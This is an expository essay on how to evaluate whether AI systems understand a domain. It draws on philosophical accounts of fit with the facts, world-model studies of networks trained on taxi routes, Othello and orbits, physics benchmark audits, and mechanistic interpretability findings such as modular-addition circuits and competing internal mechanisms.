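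A model that gets 95% on a random sample of bar exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. But inferring from that score that the model can advise a client is riskier than making the same inference about a law graduate. The two inferences would be equally safe only if any misunderstandings the model had about the law were ones that people also have. Despite its flaws, the Potemkin study gives some reason to doubt this.

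A test can also be too harsh when a model's errors have different causes from a person's. Language models process text in chunks that don't correspond to syllables, so a model may miscount the syllables in a haiku for reasons that have little to do with its idea of a haiku. A person who defined the form correctly and then made the same mistake would seem confused about what a haiku is.

The safest response is to directly test the ability that matters, instead of inferring it from another one. For a system that renews prescriptions, this means giving it many realistic renewal requests in which something has changed, such as the patient developing an ulcer, starting another drug or becoming pregnant. Asking it to define drug interactions or take a medical licensing exam would be a poor substitute. The scheme of what, why and what-if questions is still useful for deciding what to include, as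 long as evaluators don't treat success at one level as proof of success at another. They also need to repeat each case, since a system may answer it correctly once and wrongly the next time.

Direct testing works best when the range of cases is narrow enough to sample well. Renewing prescriptions for 190 drugs may be such a task, but practicing medicine is not, so a claim that a system understands medicine always covers untested cases. Researchers can try to support such a claim by looking for the mechanism inside the model that produces its answers. They can also check whether what the system has learned is true of the domain, since a system may apply a false theory skillfully.

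## Fit with the facts: whether what the system has learned matches the domain

A system with a false picture of its domain, or no picture at all, can still get most of its answers right. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe an extreme case based on the game Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so someone who scored it on legal moves would think it had almost mastered the game.

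Fit with the facts concerns the picture of the domain behind a system's answers, so it needs its own test. A better picture doesn't always produce better answers. EQUATION scored lower than LOOK-UP, although its formula is much closer to how objects fall. Baumberger describes something similar in climate science, where modelers sometimes replace a rough approximation of a process with a detailed simulation. He thinks this improves their understanding of the climate even if the forecasts get no more accurate, at least in the near term.

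### Why truth and exact match are poor scales

Baumberger wants a scale of fit that allows degrees, tolerates idealized models and covers every kind of theory, including diagrams and historical narratives. Truth meets none of these requirements well. The pendulum formula T = 2π√(L/g) is strictly false of every real pendulum because it ignores air resistance and assumes tiny swings, so it does no better than a wild guess on a true-or-false test. A finer measure would consider how many of a theory's statements are true, how central they are, and how close the false ones come to the truth, but it would require an account of what makes one false statement closer to the truth than another. It would also leave out diagrams and other representations that nobody can fully translate into statements, probably including a neural network's internal representations.

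Another candidate is *isomorphism*, an exact structural match in which every part of the model corresponds to one part of the target and all the relations between the parts carry over. Isomorphism has no degrees, so a subway map with one station missing is no more isomorphic to the subway than a blank sheet of paper is. Some philosophers have proposed partial isomorphism, which depends on how much of the structure matches. This allows degrees but compares mathematical structures, so it can't handle qualitative features.

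Baumberger therefore measures fit by similarity. Any two things are similar in some respect, so he counts only the respects that matter for the purpose at hand. In many contexts, fit depends on how many of the features that affect the target's behavior are represented in the model, and how well.

### Weisberg's similarity measure

For the details, Baumberger points to the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who adapted a formula from psychology. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated objects as collections of features and compared the features they share with those they don't. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, gives Tversky's formula as:

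S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features that objects a and b have, from a list the user has chosen. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f weights each set by the importance of its features. The coefficient θ sets how much the shared features count toward similarity, while α and β set how much the features unique to a and to b count against it. Because α and β can differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a. For example, Tversky's subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

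Weisberg replaces the two objects with a model and its target, and divides their features into *attributes* (the properties and patterns a system shows) and *mechanisms* (the processes that generate them). His example is a model of racial segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling built in the 1970s with dimes and nickels on a chessboard. Each coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind, and the coins end up in segregated clusters. The clusters are an attribute that the model shares with Philadelphia. The rule for moving is a mechanism, and Philadelphia's residents almost certainly don't all follow one simple rule.

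To get a score between 0 and 1, Weisberg turns the formula into a ratio. If the coefficients are all equal, it becomes:

S(m, t) = f(M ∩ T) / [f(M ∩ T) + f(M − T) + f(T − M)]

Here M and T are the features of the model and the target, including attributes and mechanisms. The score is the weight of the features they share, divided by the total weight of those features, the false features only the model has, and the real features the model lacks.

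Suppose a harbor town has two models of its tides. One is a tide table compiled from past records. The other is a simple gravity model that treats the Earth as a ball covered by ocean and calculates the pull of the Moon and Sun on the water.

| Feature of the real tides | Kind | Tide table | Gravity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two high tides on most days | Attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Larger tides about every two weeks | Attribute | Yes | Yes |
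| The time of high water in this harbor | Attribute | Yes | No |
| The height of high water in this harbor | Attribute | Yes | No |
| The Moon's pull | Mechanism | No | Yes |
| The Sun's pull | Mechanism | No | Yes |
| The effect of the coast and seabed | Mechanism | No | No |

The gravity model also has one false attribute, the ocean that covers the whole planet. If every feature has a weight of 1, the tide table scores 4/(4 + 0 + 3) = 0.57 and the gravity model scores 4/(4 + 1 + 3) = 0.50, so the table fits better. If only the weights change, so that each mechanism counts three times as much as an attribute, the table falls to 4/(4 + 0 + 9) = 0.31 and the gravity model rises to 8/(8 + 1 + 5) = 0.57, which makes the gravity model the better fit.

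A harbor master who wants to know when a ship can leave tomorrow should use the first set of weights, while someone who wonders what the tides would be like if the Moon were farther away should use the second. Weisberg thinks the weights depend on such goals and on background theory, where that theory is rich enough. When a theorist only wants to show that some plausible mechanism could produce a pattern, as Schelling did, the score can leave out mechanisms entirely. In fields with little established theory, reasonable people will disagree about the weights, and Weisberg hopes stating them openly will help settle their disagreements.

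This flexibility means that an evaluator who chose the weights after seeing two systems' test results could often make either one score higher, so the weights need to be chosen before the tests. It is also unclear what it means to share a feature. Khosrowi, in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, considers whether the features have to be identical, close enough in quantity, or sufficiently similar, and finds serious difficulties with each option. If the tide table is always ten minutes late, for example, its score depends on whether the evaluator counts its time of high water as right.

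Neither Baumberger nor Weisberg applies the measure to AI systems. For a program that renews prescriptions for blood thinners, an evaluator could give a large weight to the fact that an ulcer makes the drug dangerous and almost none to the color of the pills. Finding out which features the program has learned is harder, because there is no written record of what it has learned.

### Whether understanding has to be true to the facts

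Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires fit. *Factivists* hold that the representations that make up someone's understanding must be true or accurate. The best-known opponents of this view, Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, point out that scientists gain understanding from frictionless planes, perfectly rational agents and theories since abandoned. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) quotes Elgin's view that much actual science already provides understanding, not only an ideal science at the end of inquiry. For de Regt, a theory has to agree with observations, but the hidden mechanisms it describes don't have to exist.

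Factivists reply, as Chen and colleagues report, that the inaccurate part of an idealization isn't what helps someone understand. This is plausible for the pendulum. A student learns from the formula that length and gravity determine the time of a swing, which is approximately true, and leaving out air resistance only keeps the mathematics simple. The reply is harder to defend for a theory whose central claim is false.

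The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld tested de Regt's position by comparing two sixteenth-century astronomers. One followed Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the center, and the other followed Copernicus, who put the Sun there. At the time, Ptolemy's theory gave better predictions, and the Ptolemaic astronomer found it easier to use. If understanding depends only on prediction and ease of use, she understood the planets' motion better than the Copernican did. Wilkenfeld considers this a reason to reject de Regt's account, but de Regt and Victor Gijsbers accept the conclusion.

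Baumberger replies that one should compare the astronomers at an imaginary moment when both theories were equally easy to use and equally good at prediction. He thinks the Copernican would then clearly have the better understanding, and only fit with the facts could explain the difference.

De Regt could say that this only seems clear because everyone now knows who was right. But the Copernican's advantage also had practical consequences. When Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, Copernicus's arrangement could explain it and Ptolemy's couldn't. De Regt might answer that this is just later predictive success, and perhaps it is. Either way, an evaluator should test the system on questions quite unlike the ones it learned from, because a false picture is most likely to cause errors there.

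The dispute also matters less if fit comes in degrees. Baumberger argues that even someone who thinks a radically false theory can provide some understanding can accept that a better-fitting theory provides more, other things being equal. Hubert and Malfatti go further and hold that ideal understanding requires both accurate representation and sufficient truth.

### Boards and street maps

Most tests of whether a network has recovered the structure of its domain use small artificial worlds, because researchers know all the facts about them. A popular choice is Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on an 8-by-8 board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from the moves so far, using data that never mentioned a board. They then trained *probes*, small separate models that predict what is on each square from the network's internal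 activity. The probes largely succeeded, and Chen and colleagues count this as evidence that the network understands Othello on a model-based account.

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the board, but the network may not use it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that results can depend on how researchers describe the board. Probes gave different results when the researchers labeled the pieces black or white than when the labels switched according to whose turn it was, though both descriptions contain the same information.

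In 2024, Vafa and colleagues used only a network's outputs to test its picture of a domain. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

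Their method relies on a theorem from the 1950s, by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, about systems that move between a finite number of states. If two routes lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one and not the other, though it may be many moves long. This is why checking one move at a time reveals so little, as in the Connect-4 example. The researchers therefore measured two things:

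- **Compression:** when two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, how often does the network allow the same continuations after both?
- **Distinction:** when two routes lead to different states, what share of the continuations that tell them apart does the network get right?

| Training data | Next move is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction |
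|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers rounded the figures for legal moves, and no network was perfect. By the usual tests, all three networks had learned the streets of Manhattan. The first network found the shortest route between two new points 97% of the time. But the networks that learned from efficient routes did very poorly on both of the new measures, and even the one that learned from random walks recognized only half the time that two routes led to the same place.

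The researchers then tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's directions implied, using routes between 6,400 random pairs of points. Their drawing algorithm kept to the real streets until a route made that impossible. The map included streets that were labeled as running northwest but pointed east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

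A false map matters when something unexpected happens. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of moves with other legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network handled detours best, even though its map was impossible, and still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its moves were random detours. The map is the researchers' reconstruction, and even a badly distorted one may have the features that matter for getting across town. In Weisberg's terms, this network's fit is poor if all the streets count equally and fairly good if what counts is always having a legal way forward.

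Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two of Li's Othello networks, which the older tests had rated about equally. The network trained on artificial games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as the detours began. In both cases, the network learned the domain better from strange or random examples than from expert ones, perhaps because experts visit only a small part of it.

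The study also tested language models on puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only about a fifth of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network could go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law also applies to problems that don't involve planets.

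The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. It did this almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation in the data that predictions account for) above 0.9999. The researchers then used an *inductive bias probe*. A learner with only a few examples has to guess how to extend them to new cases, and its guesses reveal its assumptions. A learner that assumes Newtonian mechanics should treat two moments alike if they have similar masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small data sets from simple functions of these quantities, retrained the network on each, and compared its guesses across the data sets. It often treated very different situations alike and very similar ones differently.

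The researchers also retrained the network to predict the force itself. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger set of 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that summarized the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

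This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, as long as it is much lighter than its sun, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. The positions therefore contained little information about the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. But this can't explain the whole failure, because the positions do reveal how gravity weakens with distance, and none of the five formulas contained the inverse square of r. The network may also have represented something like force that retraining failed to use, and an outside test can't rule this out.

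To find out what the Othello networks had learned instead, the researchers retrained one to reconstruct the board from a series of moves. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to do what its training rewarded. The orbit network may have done the same, since extending an ellipse doesn't require the concept of force.

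Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often learn real regularities, but that their competence tends to consist of many pieces that each work locally instead of a few principles that work everywhere. Their internal variables also often don't match the natural variables of the domain, such as mass and distance. He calls this pattern *fractured understanding*.

It is unclear how much of this is inevitable. As Vafa and colleagues note, another group recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023, using a network whose design included Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the 2025 network didn't learn force, even with 20 billion tokens of training data. Both studies assume that a network's built-in biases affect which picture it learns, so a failure by one design shouldn't count against all of them.

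These networks were also small and were trained only on coordinates. A large language model's training text states Newton's law many thousands of times, so the model doesn't need to discover it. Judging such a model means checking whether it applies the claims in that text to the cases where they hold and not to others.

### Physics problems for the models of 2026

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results of a test with 50 new problems from across theoretical physics. Experts contributed problems whose answers were unpublished and impossible to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Most of the problems require adapting a known method to a new case. The researchers converted all the answers to numbers so that a program could check them.

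OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 either way. Because web access made little difference, the researchers conclude that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. But memory alone wasn't enough for one problem, about black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, which closely resembles a published calculation in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the problem wrong, while Astra and Opus made the necessary changes.

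The only problem that no model solved was finding the equation that had produced a given curve. The orbit network also failed to get from a curve to a law, but the comparison is weak because it rests on a single problem, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem's wording was imprecise and that the intended solution involved bending the rules.

These results are strong evidence that Astra's answers are accurate and weaker evidence about the picture of physics behind them. The researchers ran each model once and graded only the final number. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, notes that agreement on a number doesn't show that the argument leading to it is valid. Still, a model with a picture as bad as the orbit network's would be unlikely to get 49 such calculations right, because each problem combines several parts of physics in a way that no training example did.

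The mistakes that remain can also show where what a model has learned doesn't match the domain. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing, including one about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, the model combined the fragments' landing positions as if they gave the center of mass at a single moment, although the fragments can land at different times. It used a correct principle in a case where the principle didn't apply. A question like this tests fit better than a routine problem does, because a model can only get it right if it has learned the conditions under which the principle holds.

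### When the answer key is wrong

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they rechecked these with the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected the errors, and Astra's answer was right in every such case.

Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and determine the cause of each. The question or the official answer was defective in 194 cases, and the grader had rejected a correct answer in another 95. For example, one grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The model was wrong in only 19 cases. On a benchmark called CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 32% to 87.5%, although the second figure covers only 54 of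 the original 70 problems and uses answers the auditors worked out themselves.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50 of them, and the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the key. A model that gets 200 questions wrong will disagree with the key about 240 times and be right in about 40 of those cases. A model that gets only 20 wrong will disagree about 69 times and be right in about 49. Most of its apparent errors are errors in the key, and it scores 93% when it should score 98%. A model that made no mistakes would score 95%, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

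Checking the disagreements fixes only part of this problem. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. This check can find correct answers that the grader rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted, so it can only raise scores. Wrong answers are most likely to be accepted where the model and the experts make the same mistake. That could easily happen if the model learned from the experts' papers, or if the experts used AI to write the answer key, as some of Chandra's contributors did.

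Fit, by Baumberger's criterion, is still a match between a theory and the facts, and an expert's solution is only a stand-in for the facts. The problem is more serious for accounts that measure understanding by its resemblance to scientific knowledge, as one of Kareem Khalifa's criteria does. If "scientific knowledge" means what scientists currently accept, a system that corrected an error of theirs would seem to understand less than one that repeated it.

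Someone has to check each disagreement between the model and the answer key before evaluators count it as an error. Ideally the checker doesn't know which answer came from the model, and also checks a sample of the answers on which the two agree. This works well in physics, where an expert who sees a correct derivation can usually follow it and find her own mistake. It works less well in medicine and law, where two competent people can disagree about the same case. Checking is also expensive, and it gets harder as the problems approach the limits of the experts' abilities.

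The artificial worlds don't have this problem, because whoever builds a simulation knows exactly what is true in it, but few people need to know whether a system understands a game like Othello. In real domains, the best substitute for that knowledge is often to wait and see what happens. For example, Doctronic's rate of agreement with human doctors can't show who was right when they disagreed, but records of what later happened to those patients could settle some of the cases.

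## Evidence from inside the model

LOOK-UP and EQUATION are easy to tell apart because a person wrote each program and anyone can read it. The procedures inside a neural network are produced by training and take the form of millions or billions of numbers, and you can't tell from a correct answer which procedure led to it. Researchers in **mechanistic interpretability** try to find out by identifying the internal parts that produce a network's outputs and working out what each part does.

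In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They prompted the model for one more symptom to ask about, and its top answer was visual disturbances. A doctor would agree, because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision.

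Queloz and Beckmann explain that the model could have reached this answer either by relying on words that often appear together in medical texts or by identifying the disease and then recalling its other symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found a representation of preeclampsia between the patient's symptoms and the answer, along with a weaker representation of a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. When they suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

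This is good evidence that the model inferred the symptom from the disease, at least for this prompt. It doesn't show that the model would do the same for a patient with another disease, or even for every patient with this one.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model has connected.

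**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways one thing can appear. A network's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space seem to represent particular things, and researchers call these directions *features*. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

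Templeton and colleagues also set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. The model then answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Unlike the probes of the Othello networks, an intervention like this shows that the network uses the information it contains.

**State-of-the-world understanding** connects features so that the model represents facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

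**Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all. A model has it when it contains a *circuit*, a group of connected components that carries out a general procedure. A model with concepts and facts but no principles would be much like the student who memorized the textbook.

### How a network learned to add

The clearest example of principled understanding comes from a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers start over after reaching a limit called the modulus. For example, 9 + 7 = 4 on a 12-hour clock.

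Researchers trained the network on a large table of such sums. For a long time, it seemed only to memorize them, and it failed on sums outside its training data. Then one of the researchers left the training running during a vacation, and by the end of it the network was getting new sums right too. In 2022, Power and colleagues called this sudden change *grokking*, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. The network had also become simpler inside, which would be strange if it had only memorized more.

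In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that the network had found:

1. It represents each number as an angle on a circle. On a clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210.
2. It adds the angles. The sum here is 480 degrees, which is the same direction as 120 degrees, or four o'clock. The numbers start over automatically, because an angle that passes 360 degrees comes back to the beginning.
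3. It scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the sum. The score is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for a perfect match.
4. It does the same on several circles that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores.

The network needs more than one circle because a slow one hardly separates neighboring answers. With a modulus of 100, the correct answer would score 1 and the numbers on either side of it 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. A faster circle moves neighbors further apart, but it also brings some wrong answers round to the same place as the right one. If a, b and c are the two numbers and a possible answer, m is the modulus, and k is the number of times a circle turns while the numbers run from 0 to m, the total score is:

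score(c) = Σₖ cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/m)

Take 9 + 7 on the clock again, with three circles that turn once, three times and four times. (These speeds are only an illustration.)

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 or 12 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
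| 9 or 11 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.37 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The circle with k = 4 gives 4 the same score as 1, 7 and 10, and the circle with k = 3 gives it the same score as 8 and 12. Only the correct answer, 4, scores high on all three circles. It leads the next best answer by 0.13 on the slow circle and by 2 when the three scores are added.

Test results had already shown that the network could handle new sums, without anyone looking inside it. A 12-hour clock has only 144 sums, so one could test them all. The circuit also explains why the network succeeds, which gives a reason to expect success on untested sums. Such an explanation is more useful for a large model, where testing every input is impossible.

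Something similar turns up in larger models. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. The model uses circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, rather than the 12-position circle one would expect for months. On the circle of 5, for example, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle of 20 has a different position for each.

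### Many mechanisms for one answer

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) collects evidence that language models usually have many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel, rather than one good circuit for each task. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition **polyphony**. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next day's jurors. Some of the notes are expert and others are wrong, no one is in charge, and the jury must reach a single verdict on the last day.

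For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the answer is around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Neither is enough on its own, but together they give 95.

In other cases, the mechanisms compete. Researchers found a circuit in language models that uses only an argument's form to determine correctly whether it is valid. The models also contain mechanisms that respond to whether an argument's content is believable, and these can override the circuit. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument with the premises "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" than an equally valid one about apples and fruit.

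A model may also have several circuits that can each do the same job. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen and colleagues searched the early language model GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with everything else switched off. They repeated the search twenty times, with a penalty for reusing connections. The circuits they found had little in common, and no single connection was indispensable.

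The design of these models makes this likely. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each component adds its result to a shared internal state, and no central component resolves conflicts. Training on many different tasks probably makes it more likely too.

### Inferences that stop working

A language model may use separate mechanisms to explain a task and to do it, so we can't assume, as we normally do with people, that a model that can explain a task can also do it, or does it in the way it explains. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method gives the correct answer, 95, but Claude had used a different one. GPT-4o's failure to write the ABAB rhyme that it had just explained may have a similar cause, though nobody can tell from its answers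 alone.

It is also risky to infer a good method from good performance. In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and it did so reliably. They then examined the model's internals and found that it relied partly on actors' names, because some actors appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. Swapping one name for another often reversed the model's classification.

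It is also risky to infer from a network's failures that it lacks understanding. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas re-examined the network whose directions had implied an impossible map of Manhattan, and recovered an accurate map from its internal activity. They argue that the network failed because it lost track of where the taxi was on that map. When a trip was twice as long as those in its training data, or included many detours, the signal for the taxi's current position became too weak, and noise could activate the wrong intersection. If they are right, the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the network's mistakes did not accurately represent the map inside it. The network was still unreliable on detours, so the discovery of an accurate internal map gave no reason to trust its directions more.

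Evidence from inside a model can also mislead people. Suppose researchers find a good circuit for addition and later see a sum for which the model doesn't use it. They might conclude that the model is guessing, but it may be using another circuit that works equally well. Or they might find that an answer depends on a crude rule of thumb, such as looking only at the last digits, and conclude that the model doesn't understand addition. But that rule is part of a combination that gets 36 + 59 right. Queloz and Beckmann treat both conclusions as fallacies. They come from assuming that understanding must have one location, an assumption that works well enough for people.

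### Depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition that drops this assumption. It rests on *sound circuitry*, a combination of features, connections and circuits that meets two conditions. It must reflect the structure of the domain closely enough for the task, and it must be able to produce correct results reliably if the model applied it properly and nothing overrode it.

A model **understands what it is doing in a given case** when the case activates sound circuitry in the right way and that circuitry controls the output. It understands a domain to the extent that its outputs come from sound circuitry across a specified range of cases for a specified task. The circuitry can differ from case to case, and it can consist of parts that would be inadequate alone.

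Understanding in this sense has two measures. **Depth** is how accurate and general the circuitry is. **Hold** is how reliably that circuitry activates when it should and controls what the model does. A model that has only a rule for adding small numbers but always follows it has shallow understanding with a firm hold. A model that has a fully general addition circuit which other mechanisms often override has deep understanding with a weak hold. Both models will get some sums right and others wrong.

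A user who sees only the errors may not care which model she has. A developer should, because different faults have different remedies:

| Fault | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no sound circuitry | A network has only memorized its training sums | More pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data |
| The circuitry stays inactive | Extra text after a dangerous request keeps the mechanism for refusing from switching on | Post-training, which adjusts how a model uses what it has learned |
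| The circuitry gets the wrong input | The taxi network loses its place on an accurate map | Post-training |
| Other mechanisms override it | Unbelievable content leads a model to reject a valid argument | Post-training |
| The model has too little room to compute | It has to answer at once, without intermediate steps | More reasoning before the answer |

Some evidence suggests that models can fail a task in large part because their reliable mechanisms have too little influence on the output. Rai and colleagues raised models' accuracy at balancing parentheses from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying reliable mechanisms the models already had. Before this change, the models' behavior would have suggested that they knew nothing about parentheses.

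Depth is closely related to Baumberger's criterion of fit with the facts, but it also includes generality, which he would count partly under grasp. Hold is closer to his criterion of commitment, since both concern whether a theory guides what the agent does.

### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn's *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is meant to make sense of two reactions that people have to the same systems. They ask how a network could do something impressive without understanding, and how it could fail at something easy if it understood anything.

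Freeborn argues that the understanding is real because the networks pick up real patterns. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which counts a pattern in data as real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance. By this test, the network that learned modular addition understands it, because its circuit is far more compact than a table of sums.

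The fractures have to do with how networks represent the world. Many networks, including those with the most common type of artificial neuron, divide their possible inputs into regions and calculate a simple linear function in each. Together, these flat pieces can approximate almost any shape. Suppose such a network learns to predict how far an object has fallen, using examples of up to three seconds. It will approximate the curve d = ½gt² with straight lines. If the last line runs from 19.6 meters at two seconds to 44.1 meters at three, and continues in the same direction, the network will predict 93.1 meters at five seconds, when the correct distance is 122.5. Between zero and three seconds, the network could still be accurate enough for any purpose if the lines were short enough.

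Freeborn calls such piecemeal competence fractured because he measures it against the scientific ideal of a few general principles. Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word because it suggests that something has broken. They argue that having many mechanisms is a different form of organization, and sometimes a better one. In GPT-2, for example, when researchers suppressed a component that helps retrieve a name, other components compensated.

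Both views accept that a network may have many partial mechanisms, and they disagree mainly about what to compare it with. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know whether those mechanisms cover one another's gaps, and the evidence on this is mixed even for arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues found one circuit in Llama that handles many kinds of sums, while Nikankin and colleagues found that a Llama-3 model relied on a collection of rules that each worked only for certain numbers. A hypothesis about networks in general is not enough to determine how many gaps a particular model has in medicine.

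### The case for looking only at behavior

Some researchers think understanding can be judged without evidence from inside the model. The computer scientists Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham propose a test for both people and machines that depends only on how well an agent answers questions. Barman and colleagues also judge understanding by answers, as teachers do. Medical boards can license doctors without scanning their brains, so it seems arbitrary to require the equivalent for a machine.

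A more general argument for this position is that an internal difference between two systems matters to their users only if it changes what the systems do in some situation, and a good enough test of behavior will reveal any such change. Interpretability researchers themselves rely on behavior, since one of their reasons for thinking that a feature represents preeclampsia is that suppressing the feature changes the model's answer.

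Nobody knows in advance which test is good enough. The network that judged movie reviews by the actors' names would have passed an ordinary test, because the test reviews would have mentioned the same actors. A test with swapped names easily exposes the problem, but someone has to think of it, and looking inside the network is a good way to find out what to test.

Queloz and Beckmann raise a related problem for the doctor with the puzzling patient. To judge the model by how often it has been right in similar cases, she has to know which cases are similar. That depends on what is causing the patient's illness, which is what she is using the model to find out. The model's record gives her a reason to trust it now only if some property of the model persists from the old cases to the new one.

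The comparison with students is also weaker than it looks, because teachers can predict people's mistakes better than anyone can predict a machine's. Evidence about the machine's internals can fill part of this gap.

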